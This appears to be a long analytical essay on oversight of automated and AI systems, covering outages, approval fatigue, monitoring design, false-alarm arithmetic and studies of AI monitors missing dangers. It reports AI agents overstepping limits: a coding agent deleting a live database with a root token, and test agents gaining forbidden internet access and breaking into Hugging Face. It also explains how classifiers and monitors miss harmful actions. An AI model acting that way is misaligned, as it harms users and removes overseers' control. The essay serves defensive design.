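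### PocketOS, April 2026

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, it found login details that did not match. It then used a root token, a digital key with very broad powers, to run a single command that erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

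Jer Crane, the founder, blames his suppliers. He says Cursor's agent made a destructive decision by itself and the interface of Railway, which hosted the data, carried it out. TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* reports that Railway's interface allowed destructive actions without confirmation. Crane is the source for most of the story and has an interest in who is blamed. A critic could fairly ask why a test task had access to a key with power over the live database.

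PocketOS was in chaos for 30 hours. Some early accounts described its data as lost, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway later said it was back. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but not quickly enough to spare PocketOS's customers, so the planner should measure reversibility by how many hours recovery takes.

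Delayed execution would have prevented the permanent loss. If Railway had hidden the database for a few days before erasing it, Crane could have restored it as soon as he noticed. A key that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion itself. A confirmation prompt is weaker than either safeguard because an agent can answer a prompt that arrives through the interface it is already using, so the prompt has to reach a person through a separate channel.

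### Amazon's website, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal documents. A briefing for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

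The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the claim. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats this requirement as fact and recommends it to other companies for changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

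Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it requires no such sign-off, and it says in its own post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says that only one incident involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon probably did add human review. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, which required two reviews and written documentation before each change. A rule for everyone who changes those systems would be consistent with Amazon's denial, which concerns engineers using AI tools. Whether Amazon singled out AI-assisted work or insisted on senior staff remains in dispute.

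In the incident that did involve AI, a senior reviewer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, but one who consulted the same page would have approved the change. Amazon says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, which suggests a more dependable control. An automatic limit could send each change to a small part of the site first and withdraw it if sales there fall, even when everyone involved has been misled.

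### Approval fatigue and the automated alternative

Adding approval steps helps only if people examine what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, where people pay less and less attention to the requests. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, but they had to configure each new capability. Or they could switch off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

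Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone does not prove fatigue. Measuring whether users are paying attention requires requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers inserted a dangerous command that looked like a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, they caught it only about 5% of the time.

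Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an automated check that blocks actions it rates as too risky. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. In the same study, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and its detection rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Out of 1,000 such commands, people would have let through 864, nearly eight times as many as the classifier's 110.

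These figures come from the company that makes the product, and paid testers with nothing at stake may be less careful than engineers protecting their employer's data. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the classifier would probably keep some advantage in a fairer test. An 11% miss rate is tolerable for actions that staff can reverse, but not for deleting the only copy of a database, so the results don't justify replacing every approval with a classifier.

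Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or the system lacks context about its environment, and that it sometimes blocks harmless actions. Anthropic recommended isolated environments even with auto mode on. PocketOS shows why context matters. A command that is harmless in a test copy can be disastrous in the live system, and a classifier may not be able to tell which one the command will affect. A key that works only on the test copy protects the live system without relying on a person's or classifier's judgement.

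A classifier lets an organisation reserve human review for the few requests that need it. A manager can check whether reviewers are still paying attention with the same method Anthropic used, by occasionally planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and recording how many the reviewers catch.

### How many reviews a team can do

The number of actions that can wait for a person depends on how much time the reviewers have. A team can keep up only if

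changes per day × minutes per review ÷ 60 ≤ hours available for review.

Suppose ten engineers can each spend four hours a day on reviews, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Together they have 40 hours a day, enough for 160 reviews. If the platform makes 400 changes a day, reviewing them all would take 100 hours. The queue would grow by 240 changes a day and reach 1,200 by the end of a five-day week.

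In practice the queue would probably not grow like that, because someone would complain and the reviewers would speed up. To clear 400 changes in 40 hours, they could spend only six minutes on each. Requiring two reviewers for every change would cut that to three minutes per review. The organisation could then report that two people had approved every change, even though the reviewers had not had time to understand any of them.

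AI tools increase the number of changes to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to accept. Keener engineers may have adopted auto mode first, so it may not account for the whole difference. A rise of that size would take the imaginary team from 400 changes a day to 500, and from 100 hours of reviewing to 125. Layoffs can leave fewer people to do that reviewing. Roytburg notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before its March outages. It is not clear how many of those people had reviewed code.

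Sorting the actions first makes the review workload manageable. If 40 of the 400 daily changes need prior approval, two reviewers can each spend 15 minutes on every one and use 20 of the 40 available hours. The remaining 20 hours cover days when twice as many changes need approval.

The 15-minute figure should be based on measurement. A manager can plant faults in sample changes and time how long reviewers take to find them. That time may lengthen over the years, because reviewers who no longer make such changes lose the skill to judge them.

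### When permitted steps add up to harm

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose the benefits office lets its software merge duplicate records, copy bank details from the newer record to the older one, and pay approved claims. Two claimants share a name and date of birth, so the software merges their records, updates the bank details and pays one person's benefits to the other. A reviewer asked to approve any one of these steps would have had little reason to refuse.

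Huang explains that this happens because people authorise a task in ordinary language, while the permissions apply to single operations and the harm appears in the outcome. A log can contain dozens of approvals without anyone having agreed to the result. He faults the EU's AI Act for requiring human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying whether the oversight should apply to operations or outcomes.

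His examples support the argument less well than he suggests. He describes the Replit deletion as the product of many plausible steps, and treats Kiro's deletion of an environment in much the same way. But in both cases a deletion did the damage, and a rule requiring approval for any large deletion would probably have caught it. Deciding which individual actions need approval is worth doing first, and would have prevented much of the harm he describes.

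For the remaining actions, the office can limit totals as well as single actions, such as the number of bank details changed in a day. It can also split a dangerous sequence, so that no payment goes to a new account until a separate process has confirmed the account with the claimant. Or a person can approve the intended result, and software can check the actual result against it. For example, before records are merged, a caseworker might specify that no claimant's bank details may change, and the software could undo any merge that changes them.

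Google DeepMind's Intelligent AI Delegation framework, as Huang describes it, takes the last approach furthest. It proposes that nobody should assign a task to an agent unless software can verify the outcome, and that each step should have only the authority the task requires. This suits payments and data transfers, where the right answer is easy to specify. It would exclude most open-ended requests, such as "make the website faster", because nobody can list in advance everything that should stay the same. Huang accepts this, and says such a request grants a licence instead of defining a task.

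### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows how much damage a combination of ordinary changes can do. In July the company began installing a fix on the gateway servers that direct traffic for Microsoft 365, its online office software. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports an executive's explanation that the fix went out over several weeks and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The fix had a defect that was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines.

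Two further events exposed it. At 1:07 a.m. UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto gateways that also handled e-mail. About 14% of server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Servers began to fail, and their traffic overloaded the remaining ones too. At worst, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

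Moving the traffic was a normal operation, and Microsoft said the missing capacity would have had no effect on its own, so an approver reviewing either would have had no reason to object. Installing the fix gradually did not help either, because the conditions that triggered the defect did not occur during the rollout. Limiting how far an overload could spread might have contained the failure, but Microsoft's existing barriers between groups of servers failed to stop it.

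International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and caused problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, which is best treated as a rough figure.

The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Its contractor L3Harris had been replacing a copper line with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. Data flooded the network and disrupted radio and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that the stop did not cause them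 all. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the new line.

L3Harris had done the same kind of work thousands of times, so it counted as routine. But the work was connected to a network that much of the country's air traffic depended on, and Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on that network too. A planner who sorts changes by their track record will let this one proceed without a person's approval. Sorting them by how much they could disrupt would at least have moved the work to the night, when fewer planes are flying. The FAA has typically done such work during the day but has said it will reconsider the timing.

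Neither failure has a known link to AI. Microsoft ruled out AI tools and a cyberattack as causes. Officials did not connect the FAA's trouble to its new AI planning system, which had gone nationwide three days earlier. Other outages that week may be indirectly linked to AI. AI models had been finding security flaws in old software faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to install patches before attackers could exploit those flaws.

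| Outage | Cause given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect, moved traffic and missing capacity | Microsoft ruled it out |
| FAA | Incompatible routers | No known link |
| Internal communications at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching of a security flaw | The Director of National Intelligence said AI had helped find the flaw |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own hardware | A senator's spokesperson blamed botched patches |

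When Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) appeared that month, only the NSA case had an explicit, public link to AI. The evidence about the banks is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who tied the bank outages to the patches, and cites a Washington Sun report that the banks' chief executives had told Congress the same. JPMorgan's public explanation mentioned neither patches nor AI. Later findings from Microsoft and L3Harris make a common cause less likely, at least for the two largest failures, although many people, including the Director of National Intelligence, had believed that so many strange failures must have one.

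Hurried patching strains reviewers, whether or not it brought down the banks' systems. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. More reviewers help only if they can see what a patch might break. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it touches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said there isn't always time to test every update, because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

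Under the sorting rules, urgent patches should usually be subject to automatic limits rather than a person's approval. Staff can usually remove a patch, but it reaches every machine and cannot be delayed for long. A bank with 20,000 servers could install a patch on 200 of them, watch for an hour, go on to 2,000, and then do the rest. A patch that fails immediately would disable at most 1% of the servers. A defect like Microsoft's, which takes months to appear, would still reach all of them.

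## Monitoring that notices a fault when nobody is watching

When a bank patches 200 servers and waits an hour before patching the rest, the wait is useful only if something detects when those 200 have failed. Operators often notice faults without any alarm, because a figure that usually moves has stopped or the phones are ringing more than they should. After they leave, the organisation learns only about what it has arranged to measure. An empty alarm list may mean that all is well, that nobody set an alarm for this fault, or that the alarm system itself has stopped.

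### The Optus emergency-call failure

For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed from Optus mobiles in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that 455 of 605 calls did not connect, and links two deaths to the failure. Optus's network was not AI-run, and engineers were working on it when the calls began to fail. People received several signs of the fault that night and morning, but nobody stopped it until the afternoon.

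Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises and criticises the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott. Engineers from Nokia, Optus's contractor, had upgraded fifteen of eighteen firewalls without trouble. An engineer then isolated the sixteenth before upgrading it, but the procedure did not include diverting its traffic first. Three colleagues had reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step. Ordinary calls found another route automatically but emergency calls did not, so anyone who judged the network by its ordinary calls would have thought it was working.

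The monitoring did produce alerts, one at Nokia and one at Optus. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had triggered theirs. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia's command centre whether the upgrade was the cause, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the finished upgrade did not notice that more calls were failing.

Schott is astounded that engineers can overlook alerts because of upgrade work, when that work may have caused a real problem. Surfing Complexity objects that people who run systems constantly receive ambiguous signals, and that the review never addresses why dismissing these made sense at the time. The objection seems right, because an upgrade normally sets off alerts and "it's probably the upgrade" is usually a correct guess. Telling engineers to take more care will not change that. It would help more to write down, before the work starts,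 which alerts it should cause and for how long. Engineers could then treat any other alert as real.

Optus also counted failed emergency calls only for the whole country, which hid a regional failure. Telstra, which answers all Triple Zero calls, had the same problem. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its dashboards showed nothing unusual that day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The 455 missing calls were about 1.4% of the roughly 32,000 emergency calls Telstra answers on an average day, well within normal variation, but they were 75% of the emergency calls from Optus phones in the affected area.

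The larger Optus outage of November 2023 may have been visible in the national call totals. iTnews' *Comms dept staffers with Optus unable to call Triple Zero during outage* reports on a government submission which implies that Telstra noticed the outage by comparing call volumes with those of an earlier day. A method that detects a large failure can therefore give false reassurance about a smaller one.

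Phones try another company's network for emergency calls when their own is off the air or out of range. Optus's network was still on the air, which may help explain why only 66 callers got through on another one. Schott called that number puzzling. The review also points to a timer that Optus had cut from 600 seconds to 10 to fix an earlier problem with emergency calls. Other carriers' timers were much longer, and Optus has since restored the old setting.

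In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus's mobile company to the Federal Court, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). That number may include repeated attempts by the same callers.

### Signals that can replace a watcher

Most monitoring measures the health of machines, such as how busy a processor is or how many errors a program logs. These measures are easy to collect and can give early warning. But MiDAS could run smoothly as a computer system while issuing fraud findings against honest people. Detecting that requires measuring outcomes, meaning what happened to the people the service is for. The imaginary benefits office could track the share of fraud findings that claimants overturn on appeal, the share of letters returned undelivered, and the number of people who phone because their money hasn't arrived.

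An organisation can also use outcome measures to find out how much harm it has done. Chisholm told senators in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that, on the afternoon of the outage, Optus told the government the fault had affected up to 10 calls. The true figure was more than 45 times higher.

Outcome measures are slow to reveal faults. An appeal may take months, so a planner who relied on appeals alone would learn of a faulty rule long after it had done its damage. The office also needs faster signs, even if they are less direct, such as a sudden rise in fraud findings.

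Monitoring systems should also split each measure into groups small enough for a local failure to show. If the 605 Optus calls were spread evenly over 14 hours, there were about 43 an hour, of which only about 11 connected. Chance rarely moves an hourly count of 43 by more than about 13, so a regional count of connected calls would have made the drop obvious, though it would have taken longer at 3 a.m., when fewer people call. Checking eight states and territories every hour would have added little work. That makes 192 checks a day, and if one in a thousand gave a false alarm, Optus would get one about every five days.

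An organisation can detect faults without waiting for real users to fail by sending its own test transactions through the whole service. The benefits office could invent a claimant who applies every ten minutes through the public website and receives a small payment into an account the office owns. It should also invent a claimant whose claim ought to be refused, because software that wrongly approved every claim would pass the first test. The tests need to start outside the office's network, where real claimants are, and the software must treat the test claims like real ones.

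How often to test depends on how quickly a fault could cause harm. If the office tests every ten minutes and waits for two failures in a row before raising an alarm, a fault that begins just after a successful test can go unnoticed for twenty minutes, which count toward the response time.

Test calls could have greatly reduced the number of failed emergency calls at Optus. About a quarter of real emergency calls still got through, so one test phone might have missed the fault. With three phones in different places, the chance that all three connect is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, provided their calls take separate routes. If each phone had called every fifteen minutes, and staff had needed another fifteen minutes to confirm the fault and reverse the change, about 16 calls would have failed instead of 455, assuming an even rate of failures.

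Test calls would also add to the work of the people who answer real emergencies. Three phones in each of the eight states and territories would make 2,304 calls a day, increasing that work by 7%. Australian rules require carriers to minimise calls that are not genuine, and Schott's review admits that its advice that customers should test their phones conflicts with those rules. The test calls could end at an automatic answering machine just before the emergency centre, but this would leave the last link untested. The review of the 2023 outage had already recommended end-to-end tests to check that callers can reach emergency services, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Infrastructure.

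If a system has to send a message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed time, a missing message can trigger an alarm. For example, the benefits office's nightly import of wage records might have to report by 1:00 a.m., and a separate service could wake an engineer if nothing has arrived by 1:15. The import program should send the heartbeat only after its last step, because a separate timer could keep sending it after the import had frozen. The heartbeat should also include the number of records imported, since importing an empty file can otherwise look like a success.

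The service that waits for heartbeats can also fail, so two such services can send heartbeats to each other. A weekly test alarm, which the engineer on call must acknowledge, checks the rest of the route. If no acknowledgement comes, the office can find a dead phone or an out-of-date number before there is an emergency.

Users notice some faults that no designer thought of. The first customer to report the Triple Zero problem phoned Optus's contact centre just after 9 a.m., according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. AAP says the contact centre failed to escalate reports from five callers. Optus learned of the failure from another customer at 1:30 p.m. and from South Australian police at 1:50, then fixed it within minutes. If the failures were spread evenly, about 145 calls failed between the first customer's report and the one that Optus acted on.

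Contact centre staff should therefore know which problems to act on after a single report. Fifty people might have to complain about a slow web page before anyone wakes an engineer, but one report that emergency calls don't work justifies an immediate test call. The worker who takes that report needs a direct line to someone who can act. User reports remain a poor first alarm, because they arrive after the harm, and the people worst affected may be unable to make them.

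At least one channel must not depend on the system it monitors. During the 2023 outage, Telstra tried to ask the state emergency services whether they could still handle calls, but the outage hampered the effort. A company that sends its alarms through the same e-mail or chat service it is monitoring will not receive them when that service fails. The simplest precaution is to run the monitor on different machines and send its alarms over a different provider's network.

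The data used for checking should be independent too. If the office checks its payments against its own database, a fault in the database will affect both sides of the comparison, and they will still agree. The bank's record of the money that left the account is a better comparison because the office's software did not produce it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Adding signals adds false alarms, and the number can be surprisingly large when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a platform takes a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises

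10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones,

or about 1,009 altogether. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. An organisation that withdrew its operators to save labour might have to hire more people than it let go.

The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in a thousand, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Someone checking these alarms would on average dismiss about 111 false ones for every real one, which would train them to dismiss alarms.

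The alarms take 84 hours to check each day, but three people on duty around the clock provide 72, so the backlog grows by 12 hours' work every day. If a true alarm waits half a day, it is too late to stop a payment that the bank sends after 45 minutes.

The obvious response is to raise the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor sounds an alarm. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more of the harmful actions. Another response is to run a second automatic check on everything the monitor flags, and to call a person only if the second check flags it too. The table's figures for these two options are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

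| Method | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| Higher threshold | 7 of 10 | 100 | 9 hours |
| Original threshold and a second check | 8 of 10 | 50 | 5 hours |

The second check here forwards 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones. It can do this only if it uses different evidence from the first. If the first monitor flags a payment because the amount is unusual, a second monitor that also looks at the amount will probably make the same mistake. A check of whether the claimant recently reported a new child might explain the increase.

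Whether the higher threshold is acceptable depends on the action. It saves 75 hours of checking a day but misses two more harmful actions, so catching each one would take about 38 hours. That is too long for a misdirected reminder letter but perhaps worthwhile for a fraud finding that could ruin someone. The planner should set a separate threshold for each kind of action.

None of this works unless the organisation knows what share of harmful actions the monitor catches. The organisation sees the actions that the monitor flags, but it may never hear of those the monitor missed. Staff can estimate the share by planting imitations of harmful actions and counting how many are flagged, as they can for human reviewers.

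Alarms also tend to arrive together. When a shared database fails, 400 programs that use it may each raise an alarm within a minute, and checking them at five minutes each would take 33 hours. The engineer has only one fault to fix but no easy way to find it in the list. Grouping solves this by treating alarms with a common cause as a single incident and listing the database first, because everything else depends on it.

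But grouping can also hide a fault. When the engineers at Optus and Nokia connected an alert with the upgrade, they did by hand what grouping software does automatically. To avoid this mistake, the software should group alarms because one component is known to depend on another, never just because they came at the same time. Any rule that silences alarms during maintenance should expire when the maintenance is due to end. Alarms about outcomes, such as failed emergency calls, should always reach a person separately.

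### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
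| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has caught an intruder | 5 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 10 |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert. Even that alert concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents had turned to from 13 July. Investigators found the connection with Hugging Face only when they looked into the alert.

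OpenAI had earlier signs that something was wrong. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's technical report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

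As with Knight Capital's unread e-mails and the calls to Optus's contact centre, people or machines had already produced the information, but it did not reach anyone who understood it and could act. More sensors would not have fixed this. It might have helped if one team had received every unexplained observation about the agents and had time to compare a small oddity in May with another in July. That team would see many harmless oddities, so its workload has to be calculated in the same way as for any other source of alarms.

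OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than it applies to its publicly released systems. Organisations often monitor a test less closely than a live service because they assume a test can't hurt anyone. The level of monitoring should depend instead on what the system could reach if its isolation failed.

An organisation whose platform can harm outsiders should also use their reports to detect faults. It should publish a contact address, have someone read the messages even at weekends, and routinely check other companies' incident notices against its own records. Hugging Face's announcement was public for four days before OpenAI made the connection. An earlier check could have shortened that time, provided OpenAI's records showed where its agents had been. Organisations should keep such records on a separate system that the agents cannot change, because an intruder with administrator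 access can often alter the logs.

### What AI monitors add

An AI monitor is a model that reads what a platform does and flags what looks wrong. The classifiers that replace approval prompts do this before an action, and other monitors do it during or afterwards. Their main advantage is that they can read far more ordinary language than a small team could. A model could have read all 97 of Knight's e-mails as they arrived, or every note that Optus's contact centre took that morning. A simple search for "Power Peg" or "Triple Zero" would have worked too, but only if someone had thought of the phrase in advance.

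AI monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI is putting significantly more computing power into this kind of monitoring so that it can intervene sooner. When it applied its latest monitors to old records, it found that agents' unauthorised communication had increased during a training run. However, its staff had by then adjusted the monitors to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. The evidence was therefore in the records, but one can infer little from this result about whether the same monitors would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

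A monitor with narrow instructions may fail to report a danger it can recognise. Psychologists call a similar failure in people inattentional blindness. In a well-known experiment, many observers who were counting basketball passes did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In a later experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules did not report a small image of a gorilla that the researchers had added.

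Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for the same effect in AI. The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models read every description under three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and, most strictly, to "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else".

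The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when the instruction was open-ended. When the instruction was to work up the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the strictest instruction, no model reported it. Two other language models judged the answers and agreed closely.

The models could still do the job. They completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of the work-up alone. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the extra hazards were more obvious.

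Shin found the same effect with pictures. Four models had to count ribs in chest images to which Shin had added a star or a faint disc. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star while counting, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When given an open instruction instead, all four reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

A fair objection is that a model told to mention only the nodule has followed its instructions. Shin answers that the people who missed the gorilla were following instructions too. The distinction hardly matters to someone designing a monitor, because the collapsed lung goes unreported either way. The objection is also much weaker for the request for a nodule work-up, which did not forbid the model to mention anything else.

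In a further experiment, the models always reported the danger when they were asked no specific question about the nodule. When asked a single question, they almost never did, and their average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. When Shin added more questions and the answers grew longer, the Claude models began mentioning the danger again, but the OpenAI models did not. If short answers are part of the reason for these omissions, a monitor that can reply only "safe" or "unsafe" is probably at particular risk, because it has nowhere to mention a second problem.

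Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 never reported the danger when asked for the nodule work-up, although only nine pairs of its answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, even when instructed not to. An organisation therefore has to test the model it intends to use on cases that contain a danger the instructions don't mention.

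### Blind spots that monitors share

Shin addressed this by adding a second model as a reviewer. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule in each of 24 cases and left out the danger every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the same description along with the report, with instructions to flag any missing critical finding. It flagged all 24 omissions. On 24 similar cases with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts, or about 12%, and none reported a nonexistent emergency.

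The reviewer came from a different company and had a broader instruction, and either could explain its success. The instruction probably mattered more, because the same Claude model had missed about half of the dangers when asked only about the nodule. The test also had only 24 cases, so a reviewer that misses one finding in ten would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. No radiologist judged the answers, and the descriptions came from templates, so real scans may give different results.

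A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% will still get past both, and the second monitor will have added expense and unwarranted confidence without catching anything more.

Monitors can share a blind spot because they are copies of the same model, have similar instructions, or rely on the same faulty data, as MiDAS and the agency's staff did with averaged wages. A modern AI model given those figures could easily have made the same mistake, however well it reasoned. To find out how much two monitors' blind spots overlap, staff can plant imitation faults that both should catch and count how many both miss.

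If an open-ended reviewer examined every action, its false alerts would take too long to check. At the false-alert rate Shin measured, a platform with a million actions a day would get about 120,000 false alerts a day, which would take 10,000 hours to check. The organisation could instead give the reviewer a random sample of 500 actions a day, which would produce about 60 false alerts and take five hours to check.

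Such a sample would include one of the ten harmful actions only about once in 200 days, so it can't replace the narrow monitor that looks for them. The sample is much better at finding a common fault that nobody thought to look for. If a new error affects 1% of all actions, a sample of 500 will contain about five examples, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. Once a person has confirmed the error, staff can write a specific check for it and run it on all million actions.

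## Keeping the remaining staff aware of what the system is doing

To recognise a mistake in a random sample of decisions, a reviewer needs to know what a correct decision looks like and what the system was doing when it made the one under review. Staff tend to lose both kinds of knowledge once they stop doing the routine work. Some also stop looking for mistakes, even though they could still recognise one. A manager needs to know which problem the team has, because practice does little to correct inattention, and staff who have forgotten the work gain little from extra checks.

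### Recovering after the automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task and a program to help with it. They varied how much of the decision each student kept, then made the program fail. Students who had left more of the decision to the program knew less about the situation and took longer to decide without it, while those who had kept part of the decision coped better. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on a problem to receiving an answer.

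In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Participants who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse when the automation failed.

Single experiments of this size can easily mislead, so in 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. A score of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no pattern.

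| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to help while it works and to leave people worse off when it fails. The scores reflect how regularly this happened, not how much performance changed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, which the average doesn't show. It rose in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, yet some of their participants recovered badly, so lost awareness can't be the only cause of poor recovery.

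The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from explaining the situation to choosing the action. The score for performance by hand across that boundary was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that crossed it measured this, so the number is much less reliable than it looks. If the pattern is real, it matters whether the software in the imaginary benefits office only highlights thirteen identical weeks of wages, which the caseworker must still interpret, or recommends a fraud finding, which the caseworker only has to agree with.

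Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. They have a point, since only three of the 18 experiments used experts and most participants were students. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, raise a similar doubt about applying the research to office work, because the 52 papers they reviewed from the journal *Human Factors* mostly concern physical control tasks, often in emergencies. They still expect some of the effects to carry over. Office staff who rely on successful automation can lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and people who are busy with something else take longer to resume control.

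### Experienced people stop checking too

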